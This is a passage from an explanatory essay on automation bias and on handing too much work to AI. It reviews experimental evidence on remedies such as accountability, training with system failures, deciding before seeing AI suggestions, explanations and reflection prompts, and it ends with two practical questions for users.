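By this definition, losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need the skill to see the world accurately or live by their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Having AI write something isn't always disempowering either. Someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might have AI write her comment to the planning authority. She is disempowered only if the comment misstates her position. The manager might not be disempowered either, if the AI's review happened to match what she would have concluded, but her colleague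 would still have a manager who hadn't thought about his work.

Users' approval is a poor guide to these risks. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment more positively than average. People may like being told what to do, or may not yet have seen the consequences.

### Would she endorse it on reflection?

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats reliance on AI as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a stricter standard than immediate approval. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it.

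This standard respects people's right to choose what they delegate, without treating every momentary choice as final. Someone who has AI convert prices would still stand by that choice on reflection. A student who copies an answer at midnight might not stand by hers if she is taking the course to learn the subject, and the users who regretted their messages did not.

People's judgments about which work to keep are harder to rely on after they have used AI for years. A manager who no longer forms her own opinions of her staff may sincerely say that she doesn't miss it, but she can't know what she would have noticed. Her answer would mean more if she had recently written a few reviews herself. A chatbot, or the company that sells it, can't easily predict what a user would think on reflection either, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

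The standard also considers only the person who relies on AI. Even if the manager thought carefully about the two days she saved and endorsed the arrangement, her colleague would still have a complaint. When a decision affects someone else, it makes sense to ask whether that person would accept how it was made if they knew. The colleague might be happy with an AI draft that his manager had considered and agreed with, but probably not with one she signed without thinking about his work.

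## Which remedies work for which problem?

Researchers have tested several ways to make people check AI output. Some reduce automation bias, but none removes it. They have much less evidence on how to stop people from handing over work they should keep. The two problems mostly need separate remedies, because making the manager check a contract date more carefully won't give her an opinion of her colleague's work.

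| Remedy | Problem | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making people answer for accuracy | Automation bias | Worked in one laboratory study, but not with airline pilots | Time spent checking |
| Letting people see the system fail in training | Automation bias | Worked in small student experiments, for the kind of failure people had seen | Training time |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Automation bias, and some undesirable delegation | Mixed | Extra work, and more rejection of right advice |
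| Explanations | Automation bias | Help if they make checking easy, but often raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike | Reading time and false reassurance |
| Questions about the AI's output | Automation bias | Two promising experiments from 2026 | Interruptions that may become routine |
| Showing evidence against the AI's output | Automation bias | Very little | Too much information |
| Hints instead of answers | Undesirable delegation that costs skill | Mixed | Slower work |
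| Regular practice without AI | Undesirable delegation that costs skill | Indirect | Worse results during practice |
| Settling in advance which tasks to keep | Undesirable delegation of any kind | Descriptions of what people do, but no test | Time, and accuracy if the AI is better |

### Answering for accuracy

The main evidence for accountability comes from a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. They told participants that an automated aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the other instruments were always right. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors. Making participants accountable only for tracking a target, another part of the job, didn't help.

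People seem to check more when they expect to be held accountable for the result. Workplaces that make staff justify their decisions only when they disagree with a system give them an incentive to check less.

Accountability did less for professionals. When Mosier and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a study, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. Professional pilots probably already feel accountable for their flying, so an experimenter can add little.

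The closest recent chatbot experiments, by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, used financial incentives and didn't require people to explain their decisions to anyone. The incentives made people somewhat more careful, but wrong advice still did harm in both experiments.

### Letting people see the system fail

Warning people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

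In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% (apparently eight of ten) failed to notice the fault, compared with 18% (apparently two of eleven) of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to notice it. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training.

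The training didn't help with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. A trainer would therefore have to demonstrate each important kind of failure, because someone who has caught an assistant inventing a quotation may still trust the dates it gives.

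Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested how 88 students responded to an aid's wrong diagnoses on a similar task. Two of the 44 who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed a wrong one at the end of the session, compared with nine of the 44 who hadn't. It made no significant difference whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between.

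Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every display needed to see the error. Four of those five later showed little or no awareness of what they had looked at. Requiring people to open the evidence may therefore fail, because they can open it without taking it in.

These experiments lasted about two hours, so they can't show whether one bad experience would still protect someone a year later. Students' trust fell sharply after the first failure, then slowly and only partly recovered as the aid worked properly. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments are compatible with this, because training reduced errors but didn't eliminate them.

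### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time.

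Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The researchers call such obstacles "cognitive forcing functions". The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Obstacle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, on questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
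| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct, on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles helped people reject wrong suggestions but hardly changed their overall accuracy. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, we can infer that people who faced an obstacle did about five percentage points worse when it was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%). They lost about as much from rejecting good advice as they gained from rejecting bad advice. The obstacles could still be worthwhile in a job where following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring right advice.

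The three obstacles didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants found the versions with obstacles more complex and tended to prefer the designs they did worse with when the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, when scoring the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient. But when the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at identifying the ingredient to remove. Their accuracy at this rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy thinking hard and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

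Later results are mixed. The paper *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such obstacles failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Ren's students answered alone before consulting ChatGPT but still accepted most of its wrong recommendations. Deciding first can also lead people to rely on an aid too little. In the 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, two-thirds of the students who had made their own decision ignored the aid's decision.

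### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people spot the bad ones. It used three tasks, with about 100 people in each version. In two of them, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from an AI that was 84% accurate. In the third, they answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was 65% accurate. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

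Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when the AI showed only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions when it was wrong.

The law questions are the closest to using a chatbot, because the explanations were short written arguments. One of the researchers wrote a logical-sounding argument for each wrong option, and a chatbot can do the same for any wrong answer it gives.

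Recent work mostly supports this result. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can make users more accepting of a system but often don't make their decisions more accurate. They think getting users to verify the output themselves is more promising.

Explanations can help when they make an error easy to see, as the highlighted path did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' largest mazes. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. For the manager, the most useful explanation of a contract date would be the clause it came from, because she could compare the two in seconds. Three sentences arguing that the date is reasonable would take longer to read and give her nothing to check it against.

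### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two other tools, both for work that leaves at least some time to think. The first is a reflection machine, a program that asks the user questions about a recommendation. It might ask a doctor why the system suggested a particular diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, and whether anything about the patient is unusual.

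One worry is that people will defer to the second machine as they did to the first. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it offers less to defer to, because it asks questions and doesn't state facts. But if it always asks about the date and never about the price, the manager may still assume that the price is fine. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that people may learn to click through the questions without thinking, and suggest making the follow-up questions unpredictable.

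The second tool is a defeater, a signal built into the system that gives the user a reason to doubt its output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind a recommendation, for example by warning that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as laboratory results that fit another disease. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, but warn that too many such signals could overload people or lead them to ignore every signal.

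They report no experiment on either tool, although other researchers have tested similar ideas. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

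Ren's reflection prompt, which went with a lower acceptance of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, is also similar to a reflection machine.

The closest test of a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the AI's answer is wrong, used a maze path that turned blue after crossing a wall. The color change worked for everyone who saw it, but it marked every error perfectly, which a real system couldn't do. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, some explanations also highlighted evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

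A defeater also creates a new automated cue. People may come to treat its silence as proof that the output is right, which would lead to omission errors.

### Remedies for delegating too much

Giving hints instead of answers can protect learning, but not reliably, since it helped in Bastani and colleagues' study and not in Cao's.

The AI can also give contrastive explanations, which compare its choice with an alternative. Trattner cites a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose exercises with AI help. Those who received contrastive explanations did better on their own immediately afterwards than those who received ordinary ones. The study doesn't show whether the benefit lasted.

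Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes its author's research, in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this is right, hints could also reduce later automation bias, but the article reports only an association between direct answers and growing reliance.

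Trattner proposes a trial of AI fact-checking with four groups. One group would see the AI's verdict first. A second would see the evidence and have to judge the claim before seeing the verdict. A third would practise without AI, and a fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. This would show how well people can judge claims on their own after each method, which accuracy during practice can't show.

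The evidence for regular practice without AI is mostly indirect. Pilots get worse at skills they rarely practise, which suggests that practice should help but doesn't show how much is enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did many examinations without AI. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, that much practice didn't prevent it. Di Santi and Florida propose periodic tests with the AI switched off, which could show whether someone needs more practice.

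Neither hints nor practice helps when the reason to do a task yourself has nothing to do with skill. The manager may be able to judge her colleague's work and still leave it to the assistant. The obvious remedy is to decide in advance which tasks to keep. If she decides each time, a single review will seem unimportant next to the hour the assistant would save her.

Some people already seem to have such rules, like the teachers in Farooq and colleagues' study who handled the learning objectives themselves. But interviews can't show whether people would follow a rule made in advance when they have a busy week. Following the rule also leads to worse work if the AI is better at the task, and this may affect someone other than the user.

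### Why the remedies don't transfer

A more accurate model is the simplest remedy for wrong output, but it can increase undesirable delegation. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the user over-relied in about 145 cases. Suppose a new model reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%. If she uses it the same way, the total falls to about 109: 10 wrong outputs and 99 accurate ones that she shouldn't have asked for. But if the better results persuade her to hand over 150 decisions she should make herself, instead of 100, the total rises to almost 160. An auditor who counted only errors would miss this increase, because errors would still fall from 50 to 10.

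More checking doesn't help with these decisions either, because it can't replace a judgement that the manager never made. Holding her accountable for the accuracy of her colleague's review wouldn't help, because the review is already accurate.

Remedies for undesirable delegation often don't reduce automation bias either. The manager could write every staff review herself and still send suppliers whatever date the assistant gives her.

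A few remedies can help with both problems. Someone who decides before seeing the AI's answer has at least made her own judgement, even if she then changes it. Practice without AI can preserve the skill she needs to recognise an error. Accountability can also help if people have to answer for their reasons as well as the result. If the manager knew she would have to discuss the review with her colleague, she would have a reason to think about his work first. STOC's requirement that an author explain the paper on video works similarly.

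### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to help overseers stay aware of it.

Making users aware of the risk is among the weaker remedies. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid might fail, as did Reichenbach and colleagues, and many of the students who had only the warning still made errors. Providers could go further by letting overseers practise on cases that the system gets wrong.

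Teaching users about automation bias also changes only the users, while Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to technical design and organisations as well. An overseer who knows about the bias may still have only ten seconds per case, or a boss who questions her decisions only when she disagrees with the AI. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the AI Act and the GDPR do not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together.

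The clause also leaves out undesirable delegation, because it concerns how far people rely on a system's output, not whether they should have given it the task. An overseer could be fully aware of automation bias and check every output, yet still let the system make a judgement that she had a duty to someone else to make herself.

### Two questions for users

Someone deciding how to use AI for a task can ask two questions:

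1. Could I tell if this were wrong?
2. Is this mine to do even if it is right?

The first question helps prevent automation bias and, more generally, the acceptance of wrong output. She can answer yes only if she has something to check the output against and knows enough to recognise an error. The second question is about undesirable delegation, and the answer is yes if she needs the practice, owes someone her own judgement, or wants to understand or do the thing herself. No experiment has tested this pair of questions, but they separate problems that a general warning to "be careful with AI" would not distinguish.

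When a letter tells a supplier the end date of a contract, the manager can check the date because the contract is on her other screen. The supplier only needs the right date, so it doesn't matter much whether she writes the letter herself. She can let the assistant draft it, but she should find the date in the contract before she reads the draft. If the assistant becomes so accurate that checking every letter is no longer worthwhile, she should still check some of them. Finding no errors shouldn't reassure her too much. If 2% of the dates were wrong and she noticed 60% of the errors, she would have about a 55% chance of finding none in 50 letters.

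Now suppose she asks a chatbot whether her company can deduct a certain expense from its taxes. She couldn't tell if the answer were wrong, because a wrong answer could sound just as reasonable. She doesn't need to work this out herself, but she needs a better source than the chatbot. She can ask the chatbot which rule its answer depends on and read that rule in the tax authority's guidance, or she can ask an accountant. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer again isn't much of a check. If the sum is tiny, she might reasonably accept the answer and the small risk.

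The judgement in the performance review is hers to make, even if the assistant's draft is accurate. She should look through the project records and write down what she thinks of her colleague's year before she asks for a draft. The assistant can then turn her notes into a review and point out projects she forgot, and she can check its facts against the records, as she would check the date in the letter. If her colleague asks, she'll be able to explain why the review praises his planning but doesn't mention his work with clients.
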